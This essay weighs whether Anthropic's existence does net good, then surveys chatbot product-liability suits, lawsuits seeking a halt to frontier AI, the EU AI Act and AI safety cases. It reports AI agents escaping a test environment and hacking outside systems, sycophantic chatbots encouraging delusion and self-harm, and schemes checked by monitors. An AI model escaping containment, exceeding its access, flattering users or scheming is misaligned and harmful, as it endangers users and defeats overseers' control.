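One critic's long essay on an online forum starts with work done before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and several other future founders published "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves as its data, computing power and size increase. By the critic's figures, the team increased computing power 10,000-fold in about three years, and these results showed every competitor what to do next.

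The usual defence is that someone else would soon have done the same. The critic disputes this by citing the journalist Karen Hao's reporting on the companies most likely to have done so. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but even after GPT-3 appeared, its leaders turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out. Chinese technology companies also treated large models as one project among many until then. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. On this view, nothing Anthropic has done since could make up for the lost time.

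This is good evidence that the race was not inevitable, because it concerns what well-funded rivals did when they knew about GPT-3. But the critic is comparing our world with one in which Amodei's circle saw GPT-1 in 2018, refused to build anything bigger and organised against those who would. If Anthropic had not been founded in 2021, GPT-3 and the scaling laws would still have existed. The early acceleration therefore counts against decisions the founders made at OpenAI, and it gives some reason to distrust their later judgment, but it isn't an effect of Anthropic's existence.

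The critic also argues that founding a competitor sped things up further. This argument does concern the company, but the evidence for it is thinner. Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic, and someone in another online discussion suggested that without Anthropic, Amazon would probably have had no other serious competitor to OpenAI to invest in. Another commenter replied that companies such as Elon Musk's xAI would probably have started anyway once ChatGPT became famous.

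Some defenders accept that the early work sped up AI but think this was good. They argue that if developers had started later, more powerful chips would already have been available, and AI would have passed through its most dangerous stages faster, leaving less time to study it. The critic answers that the supply of chips was never fixed, because the boom led Nvidia, the main manufacturer, to design and produce more of them. One defender conceded that AI now has more computing power than it would otherwise have had, but still thought the early start would make the later stages slower. Neither had a model that could settle the question, and the critic admitted not knowing how to build a sound one.

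The story *the counterfactual quiet agi timeline* uses a still earlier baseline, a world in which worries about safety never led anyone to found an AI laboratory. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, never talked to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. The piece accepts that these laboratories accelerated progress, but objects that people who blame the safety movement for this seem to assume that AI developers would have paid attention to safety anyway. Anyone who compares our world with one without this acceleration also has to decide whether developers in that world would care about safety.

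### A company measured against its promises

Other critics judge Anthropic against its own earlier statements. Anthropic said it built large models because some safety research is impossible without them. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. At least two early investors left talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models ahead of its rivals'. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic said advanced the frontier, and later releases have regularly done so. Some employees said that holding back had been an early priority but never an explicit commitment.

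Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, describes a similar drift in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announces that it has signed a public statement complaining that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

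These criticisms compare Anthropic with a version of itself that kept its word, or one whose conduct matches its warnings, rather than with a world without Anthropic. A company could break every promise and still be better than whatever would have replaced it. Mowshowitz (2026) allows for both judgments in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

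Broken promises do matter to Carlsmith's argument, though, because its positive side is partly a prediction about what Anthropic will do under pressure. Suppose a well-timed public alarm would do 100 units of good and the company's contribution to the race does 40 units of harm. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would raise the alarm gets an expected total of +20. If its record persuades them that the chance is only 20 per cent, the total falls to −20, even though their values and their view of what would replace the company haven't changed.

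On the other side, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and embedding outside evaluators in the company. These recent steps are real sacrifices for a business competing with other AI developers.

Even so, Zarkesh left about three months before writing the letter, partly from no longer feeling confident "that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". The familiar reasons are that Anthropic pushed the frontier of AI, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers who trained their models on Claude's answers. A less familiar reason is that if Anthropic's leaders justify racing by saying that their rivals can't be trusted, they have an incentive to go on thinking badly of those rivals. On this account, their distrust makes a world without Anthropic look worse, and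 it also makes it harder for the companies to agree to slow down.

The incentive is surely real, but it doesn't show that the low opinion of rivals is wrong. Zarkesh says hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, including staff at other laboratories, strengthened these doubts. That is useful testimony, although people who have left a company also have a motive to believe they were right to leave.

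### An empty field or two rivals?

In 2026 a commenter on another forum complained that critics of Anthropic often don't ask what would be there instead. The commenter thought the likely alternative was a field led by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and asked whether government testers would then have as much access to frontier models, whether safety research would get the hundreds of billions of dollars that the commenter expected it to receive, and whether another developer would have started anything like Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software so that they can be fixed. The commenter was uncertain whether Anthropic had been good overall, but thought that showing it had sped up AI was not enough to prove it bad.

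*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed, but lists among the points in Anthropic's favour that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. According to the post, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do safety research, but that lead will probably be less than a month.

Such influence is hard to prove. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. But the British government had asked the leading companies to publish such policies before its AI safety summit. Anthropic had been lobbying for these policies in London, so it may deserve some credit for the request.

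The obvious objection to the 2026 commenter's comparison is that it takes the race for granted. In a separate discussion, one participant argued that ending the race now requires removing two leading companies, whereas without Anthropic it would require removing only one, which is easier. The comparison misses this advantage if it assumes that nobody ever intervenes again. With two equal competitors instead of three, each is also 1.5 times as likely to win, so each has more to gain from making its own AI safe. Others answered that Anthropic's people and money would go elsewhere. If they went to OpenAI, it would be larger and perhaps no easier to stop than two smaller companies.

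In the same discussion, one participant's verdict on Anthropic depended on which other companies were in the field. Looking back, this person thought founding Anthropic had been a good choice, because OpenAI's leaders seemed less trustworthy and the race would have continued regardless. But the participant also thought that founding OpenAI had been bad, and that humanity would be safer if Google's parent company took over both. The participant argued that Google's parent has less commercial need to hurry and better security.

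A rough guess by another forum user shows how much turns on replacement. If an average AI company does 100 units of harm per dollar, this person suggested, Anthropic does 75. Read as harm before anyone asks where the money would otherwise have gone, these figures allow a simple calculation. Let s be the share of Anthropic's spending that average AI companies would have done in its absence, and assume that the rest would have gone to something harmless. Then

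value of Anthropic per dollar = 100s − 75

which is positive only if s is above 75 per cent. At 90 per cent the world is better with Anthropic by 15 units per dollar, and at 60 per cent it is worse by the same amount. Both sides could accept that Anthropic is a quarter less harmful than its rivals and still disagree about whether it should exist.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) objects on moral grounds to treating the race as fixed. He has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. Anthropic's leaders can speak to governments and bargain with rivals, so they have less reason to treat OpenAI's plans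 as given than a student with no influence over the company.

Carlsmith partly agrees. He wants Anthropic to support efforts to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race even if no other company does. But he rejects the argument that Anthropic should already act as it wants every competitor to act, because some competitors seem determined to keep going whatever anyone else does. Zarkesh, who found that rivals increasingly share Anthropic's concerns, is more hopeful about cooperation.

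### Facts, baselines and values

The participants often answer each other as if they disagreed about a single thing. Sorting their disagreements shows which ones more evidence could reduce.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Would Google have built very large language models by 2023 without GPT-3? | Fact | Internal documents and testimony from the time |
| Have rivals adopted safety practices because of Anthropic? | Fact | Accounts from the people who made those decisions |
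| Does the imagined history begin in 2018, in 2021 or today? | Baseline | Saying which decision is in question |
| Should we compare Anthropic with its absence or with its own promises? | Baseline | Giving a separate verdict for each |
| May a company put everyone's life at risk if refusing would leave them in greater danger? | Values | Moral argument |
| Does a broken promise count against a company whose effects are good? | Values | Moral argument |

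The most important factual disagreement is about how hard it is to make very powerful AI safe. The table leaves it out because nobody can do much to settle it yet. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods, while for people who believe it is much harder than that, things look grim for everyone. If Anthropic's kind of research cannot succeed, much of the positive side of Carlsmith's comparison disappears, but the harm from speeding up the race remains. If it can succeed, the benefits may justify losing a few months. Two people could therefore agree about everything Anthropic has done so far and still reach opposite verdicts.

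People on opposite sides of this dispute differ less in their values than its tone suggests. Carlsmith, who went to work for Anthropic, thinks it is wrong for any private business to have the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger. Many of the company's harshest critics would say the same, but they disagree with him about what to do while companies have that power.

### Working for a company one doubts

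Carlsmith doesn't think the verdict on Anthropic settles whether he should work there. He knows people who care about safety and work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he believes many of them are right to stay. The respondent who doubted overall verdicts on OpenAI in 2020 relied on a similar distinction in still suggesting that a job there was worth considering.

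The reasoning is arithmetically sound. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees does 100 units of harm a year, an average of 0.1 each. A new safety researcher might add 0.1 units of harm by strengthening the company, while her research prevents 0.3. The world would then be better without the company but, given that the company exists, better with her working there. If someone almost as good would otherwise have taken the job, she contributes less but also adds less harm.

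The opposing view is that one shouldn't strengthen a harmful institution. Carlsmith accepts this as a first approximation, since a new employee will usually push the company further in the direction it is already going, but he thinks the effects of a particular job can outweigh this. It is unclear how often they do, because safety work can strengthen a company in ways its staff don't intend. The critic of the founders' early work gives the example of training models on human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI developed this technique partly to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn GPT into a product that companies could sell. Similarly, someone who joins Anthropic to make Claude better behaved will probably also make it more popular.

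The type of job makes a large difference. Zarkesh began with research on training models to operate computers and later led a team that built internal tools for researchers. Better tools speed up nearly everything a company does, so someone in that role has good reason to care whether the world is better with the company in it. Carlsmith's job was to help decide how Claude should behave, which gave him more of a chance to change the company's direction. One can consistently think that Zarkesh was right to leave and that Carlsmith was right to join.

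Employees may also become worse at judging the company. A reader told Carlsmith that people with influence over safety decisions should not hold shares whose value could fall if they advised caution. Carlsmith writes that he will arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave or to see Anthropic's shares lose value, but admits that some risk of bias remains. Colleagues may influence employees more than money does. Zarkesh was already questioning Anthropic's effect on the world before resigning, but did not recognise the full extent of the motivated reasoning until afterwards. An employee's conclusion that their own work is an exception therefore deserves suspicion, particularly if the work pays well.

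Some people would refuse the job even if taking it did more good than harm. They may hold that nobody should take part in an enterprise that endangers everyone without their consent, just as someone might refuse to work for an arms dealer however many shipments they could delay. Carlsmith's main reply is his intuition that certain safety researchers he knows at Anthropic are acting rightly as well as usefully. If that intuition is reliable, the rule against joining harmful institutions has exceptions. But people who accept the rule are unlikely to share the intuition, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

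Staff who agree about the danger make different choices. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), prominent employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the departing researcher's view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Their agreement perhaps carried more weight because they still worked there, but it could also reassure the public that worried people were in charge. Carlsmith tried to limit that reassurance by publishing exactly how far he endorsed the company.

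A favourable verdict on Anthropic wouldn't settle the matter either. A good company can offer someone a job that makes AI more dangerous, or one that wastes their abilities. Carlsmith thought that if he ever left the company, it would most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.

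## Do courts and regulators judge whole products or particular acts?

A judge can rule on a claim against an AI company without deciding whether the world is better with the company in it, because the person suing usually has to prove something much narrower. American courts judge most dangerous products by comparing them with slightly different versions, and most lawsuits over chatbots follow that pattern. A lawsuit from November 2026 seeks a broader remedy, a halt to more capable models. European law mainly applies once a company puts a model on the market.

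### The safer version

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the company's own design, as when a bottle of lemonade has a mouse in it. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so courts need another standard to judge it. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a teaching text for law students, describes two. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Its best-known version is in section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts may adopt the Restatement or ignore it.

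Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". Someone who loses a finger to a power saw might argue that the manufacturer could have fitted a blade guard and that the guard would have prevented the injury. The jury considers what the guard would have cost, whether it would have made the saw harder to use, and whether it would have caused other injuries. The jury does not have to estimate the overall value of power saws, because carpenters would have had a saw with or without the guard.

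Under this comparison, a court can find a product defective even if it does more good than harm, and can find no defect in one that does more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot does $500 million of good and $50 million of harm a year, and a filter would prevent $20 million of the harm at a cost of $5 million in lost usefulness. Without the filter, the design is probably defective, although the chatbot does ten times as much good as harm. Suppose another chatbot does $10 million of good and $30 million of harm, and every known way of making it safer would cost more than the harm it prevented. That design passes the test, although people might be better off if nobody sold the chatbot.

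### Condemning a product without a better one

In 1974 Gary O'Brien dived into an above-ground swimming pool that held about three and a half feet of water. His outstretched hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and he hit his head. At the trial, an expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the latex in some in-ground pools, but knew of no above-ground pool with a bottom made of anything but vinyl. The judge did not let the jury consider whether the design was defective.

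In 1983, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a new trial in a case about a swimming pool. According to LexPlug's *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp*, a jury may find a product defective because its risks outweigh its utility, even if the plaintiff does not prove that a safer design was feasible. This comes close to a verdict on the whole product. If the pool could not have had a better bottom, the obvious alternative was not to sell it, and someone then has to guess whether customers would have swum in a lake, bought a deeper pool or not swum at all.

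There is a good argument for not requiring every plaintiff to describe a safer version of the product. Such a requirement would give the maker of a useless and dangerous product the most protection from liability when the product could not be made safer. The main objection, raised by one judge in a partial dissent, is that juries would be deciding which products companies may sell without paying for every injury.

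New Jersey's legislature soon took most of this power away. According to historical material from the New Jersey Courts, concern grew in the mid-1980s that large awards were burdening manufacturers and discouraging new designs. A 1987 statute generally gives a manufacturer "an absolute defense", as one of the courts' model jury instructions puts it, if no practical and feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. The statute makes an exception for egregiously unsafe products that have little or no usefulness and whose dangers ordinary users can't be expected to know.

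The Restatement leaves a similar gap in comment e to section 2, which suggests that a plaintiff shouldn't need to show a safer alternative when a design is so dangerous, and has so little social value, that it is "manifestly unreasonable". Its example is an exploding cigar that burns somebody's face. The comment also discusses a toy gun that fires hard pellets. If the court describes the product as a toy gun, one that fires soft balls is a safer alternative, but there is no alternative if the court describes it as a realistic toy gun that fires hard pellets. So even the narrow comparison depends on how broadly the court describes the product.

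Some lawyers opposed having any exception, and *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, a student note from Cornell, argued for removing it from the Restatement. The exception lets courts condemn a whole product, but it is unlikely to apply to general-purpose AI. A jury might treat a chatbot marketed to children as a romantic partner like an exploding cigar. It would be much harder to persuade a jury that a model which also writes software and explains medical letters has almost no social value.

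### Why courts left cigarettes on sale

American courts have mostly declined to call cigarettes defective just for being cigarettes, even though they have killed many people. The Restatement's previous edition, from 1965, said that "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful. It judged tobacco against what people expected of tobacco, so a cigarette contaminated with something unexpected could be defective, but an ordinary one that slowly killed the smoker was not.

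The 1998 Restatement gives a different reason. According to comment d, courts have not imposed liability on whole categories of widely used products, such as alcohol and firearms, without some further defect. They have generally thought legislatures and agencies were better placed to decide whether such products should be sold. A jury hears from one injured person and one company, not from the millions of people who use the product without injury, and the next jury might disagree. An agency can hold hearings, define what it is banning and give shops time to clear their shelves. American regulators banned lawn darts this way in 1988.

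People may also want to take the risk. Ausness lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that sometimes prevail over safety in product liability law. This argument is reasonable for whiskey, but it is weaker for an addictive product, and weaker still when the product endangers people who never chose to use it, as would happen if somebody used an AI model to make a biological weapon.

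Plaintiffs who challenged the design of cigarettes had to propose a safer design, and courts disagreed about what counted as one. In 2008 New York's highest court rejected the argument that companies should have sold only light cigarettes, because nobody had shown that smokers would find them as satisfying. In 2013 the highest court in Massachusetts instead judged alternatives from the viewpoint of a rational, informed consumer whose freedom of choice was not substantially impaired by addiction, so a cigarette too weak to be addictive could count as a safer alternative.

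A court could face the same choice over a flattering chatbot. If users come back because it agrees with them, they may consider a more honest version a worse product. A court following the New York approach would count much of that dissatisfaction in favour of the original design, while one following the Massachusetts approach might not.

### What the chatbot plaintiffs want changed

*November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reported seven new product liability suits against OpenAI that month. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that a San Francisco court ordered twelve cases against the company to be coordinated in February 2026. Such an order puts related cases before one judge and does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective.

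The plaintiffs in two San Francisco cases against OpenAI challenge how its products were designed, and they do not have to argue that ChatGPT should never have existed. In an *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Brooks, 2025), Allan Brooks of Ontario accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of designing ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and distributing it without any warning. He attributes his injuries to "deliberate design choices" rather than a glitch, and he wants damages and an order for reasonable safeguards. In the other case, from April 2026, a woman alleges that OpenAI designed its model GPT-4o never to say no. According to her complaint, it encouraged a 53-year-old entrepreneur's delusion that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry.

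The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, asked for more specific changes: age checks, parental controls, refusals that users could not bypass, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI could already have used those flags to trigger an intervention, so the proposed design would have needed little new technology.

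Events outside the courtroom also help show what was feasible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, so the safer alternative for that fault was the previous version. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, after the Raines had sued. In strict liability cases, California courts generally let juries hear about improvements a company made after an injury, which could help plaintiffs injured before the controls existed.

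Each proposed change still has drawbacks. Ending every conversation that mentions suicide would cut off people who find it easier to talk to a chatbot than to anyone else, and some of them might come to harm. Technical limits also restrict the alternatives. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If nobody knows how to train a model that stays careful for hours, a more careful model is not a feasible alternative, though a separate program that interrupts the conversation may be.

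California's rule favors plaintiffs more than the Restatement's does. Under *Barker v. Lull*, a 1978 decision by the state's Supreme Court, a plaintiff who relies on the risk-benefit test has to show only that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Whether a safer alternative existed is one factor the jury considers, along with the gravity and likelihood of the harm. A California jury could therefore, in principle, find against a design that nobody knows how to make safer, but the claim would still be about a particular design and the person it injured.

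The best-known early ruling came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

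If courts keep to that distinction, they will judge a company's decisions about who may use a chatbot and when to interrupt it, rather than each sentence it produces. Judging the design also suits these cases because the court has to decide who should pay for one person's injury, and most of the good and harm that ChatGPT does to everyone else is irrelevant to that.

### Asking a court to stop the next model

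Governments have asked courts for wider orders. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants the court to find that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida" is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the community. Such a finding would come close to judging ChatGPT's whole deployment in one state. In September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

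Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that this request was still pending in mid-November. It also describes suits by eight other states, which want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. These requests would let OpenAI continue if it met that condition, so they mostly concern how it develops new models. OpenAI replied to Florida that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

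On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a court to bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than any it had on that date. They also want the court to bar the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

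The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers much more than competition between businesses. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Courts disagree on how to decide whether a practice is unfair to consumers. Some weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the conduct. Some ask whether the practice conflicts with a policy expressed in an existing law. Others ask whether consumers suffered a substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

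Private plaintiffs can get an injunction under this law, but not damages, and only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the threat from AI. The claim matters because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it spends staff time and other resources responding to a practice, not counting the cost of the lawsuit.

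Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two concern development: letting AI systems improve themselves, and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The others concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

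Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. The complaint also alleges unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It quotes the companies' leaders and documents at length, including Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

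The requested order would leave current models on sale. California courts decide whether something is a public nuisance partly by comparing the gravity of the harm with the social value of the conduct. If the conduct is the development of more capable models, a court would weigh only the extra benefits of those models against their extra danger. The usefulness of today's ChatGPT would not count in the companies' favour.

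Suing all five developers also makes it harder for each to argue that the others would fill the gap if it stopped. Developers outside the suit could still fill it, and a judge in San Francisco has little power over those in China. The complaint objects that "no other industry is allowed to treat" its development of unsafe products as inevitable. The criticism is fair, but it does not show how much danger would remain if only these five stopped.

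The proposed limit is also less clear than it looks. A new model might be better than its predecessor at programming but worse at biology, so a judge would need some way to decide whether it was "more capable" overall. Each company would also have to stop at its own level, so a developer that was behind in November could not release a model equal to one a competitor was already selling. Such a model might add little to the danger, but allowing it would let everyone catch up with the leader.

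Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of misbehaving systems increasingly persuasive but the case for this particular injunction considerably harder to make. He objects that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Nobody can predict aircraft or medicines with complete certainty either, yet people use them because somebody assesses and manages the risks. The comparison also partly supports the nonprofits, because a regulator must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers.

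A break-in at a health database is good evidence for ordering a company to contain its agents better. It is weaker evidence that the next model could kill everyone, the danger that would best justify stopping development altogether. The second request, against AI systems conducting their own research, concerns a particular practice and would be easier to grant without judging all future models.

By 13 November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and none of the companies had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny.

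### Placing a model on the European market

Most duties for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act apply when a company places a model on the EU market, an act that is easier to identify than an unfair practice. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A company also does this when it builds a model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot to Europeans.

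The law has this form partly because the EU's treaties give it the power to harmonise rules for the single market. It therefore often regulates products when companies start to sell them, as it does with toys and machinery.

The Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will, so this duty can arise during training.

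The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; serious cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, they normally define measurable risk tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They state which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards, then test the model and leave a margin for error.

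Suppose a company decides that a model may explain textbook biology, but is unacceptable without strong filters if it can guide a novice through making a known virus. Its new model can guide a novice through most of the steps. The model is still below the limit, but the company might have to treat it as if it were over because of the safety margin. The company must then decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. If not, it can add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold it. The commitment covers continued development and use as well as sale.

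This is a largely non-comparative verdict on a whole model, like the limits in Anthropic's scaling policy before 2026. Its weakness is that each company proposes its own tiers, so the standard for "acceptable" may be stricter at one company than at another unless the Commission's AI Office objects.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and request changes. It can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore remove a whole model from the European market without deciding whether the world would have been better if nobody had trained it.

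The AI Office's powers before a model's release are less certain. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release. On a plain reading, an experiment with an unreleased model falls outside the Act even if it goes badly wrong.

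Lawyers who favour a wider reading can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The research exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into a real company's servers are plainly acting outside the laboratory. But the Act's rules on real-world testing seem to be written for planned trials, not escapes. The wider reading is strongest when the model in the experiment was already on sale, because its provider has a continuing duty to manage its risks. For a model that has never reached the market, the narrower reading seems more natural.

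A model that a company doesn't plan to sell is even harder to classify. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption probably covers Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 if the model only makes the company's researchers faster, but it may not if staff use Model 2 for work that is essential to the models Europeans pay for.

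## Should frontier AI be judged as a whole or decision by decision?

European law ties most of a developer's duties to the decision to place a model on the market. Many people think moral judgments should similarly focus on whether particular decisions about training, internal use and release were right, rather than whether a model or deployment is good. Decisions are often easier to judge, but they are less definite than they look, and some dangers become apparent only when someone considers many decisions together.

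### Why decisions are easier to judge

Judging AI decision by decision makes it possible to hold specific people responsible. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has been under revision since August, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. If a release goes badly, an investigator can ask whether the group gave a warning and who overruled it. No single person or group approved OpenAI's overall place in the world, which resulted from choices by investors, rivals, governments and many customers.

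The person deciding also tends to have fairly few alternatives. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs a committee of OpenAI's board, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Someone assessing such a request has to compare two launch dates and doesn't need to decide whether OpenAI should exist.

Developers also make decisions one after another, so they can learn from one before making the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. The decision to let staff use the model had relied on inadequate tests, but it exposed few people and the company could reverse it.

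### Safe for what, and where?

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail also judge a system for a specific use and setting rather than in general. They write a safety case, in which they use evidence to argue that the system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment" (the standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). They start the safety case when development begins and update it until the system goes out of use.

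*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case as claims, evidence and arguments that connect them. Suppose a company wants its staff to write software with a new model. Its main claim might be that using the model this way will not lead to serious sabotage. It might support this by arguing that the model shows no inclination to sabotage anything, that a monitor would catch it if it tried, and that engineers could undo the damage. The evidence for the monitor might be that it caught 97 of 100 attacks that testers planted. A critic can then challenge a specific part of the argument, perhaps by showing that the monitor misses attacks spread over several days.

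A safety case for one setting may not apply in another. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the main claim covered only Google's internal deployments. A hospital that built the same model into its own software could not rely on the safety case. The paper considers the argument unsound even for internal use, because the people who wrote and reviewed it had identified objections that remained unresolved. It recommends that developers give customers a document stating the conditions under which a model is safe to use, as makers of railway and car components already do for their parts.

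Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more generally in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that, with a few exceptions, people can't meaningfully ask whether an AI is safe without specifying a context. For example, a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, can be worded exactly like an honest one. The model that writes it may never receive the attachment, so it could avoid helping fraudsters only by refusing to write emails at all. One exception to their argument is sexual imagery of children, which is wrong to produce however it is used. They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents.

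If they are right, "Is this model safe?" is incomplete in much the same way as "Is this model good?" A release decision fills in some of the missing details, since the developer has to choose who gets the model and with which protections. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. This is compatible with most of the original essay. Better brakes make a car safer on nearly any road, but how safe the car is also depends on where and how people drive it.

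The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with the essay. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents escaped during an internal hacking test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. A safety case that relies on a sealed test environment fails if the model breaks out. The developer has to show that the environment will contain the model, which depends partly on what the model can do and tends to do. For this danger, safety is closer to being a property of the model than it is for phishing.

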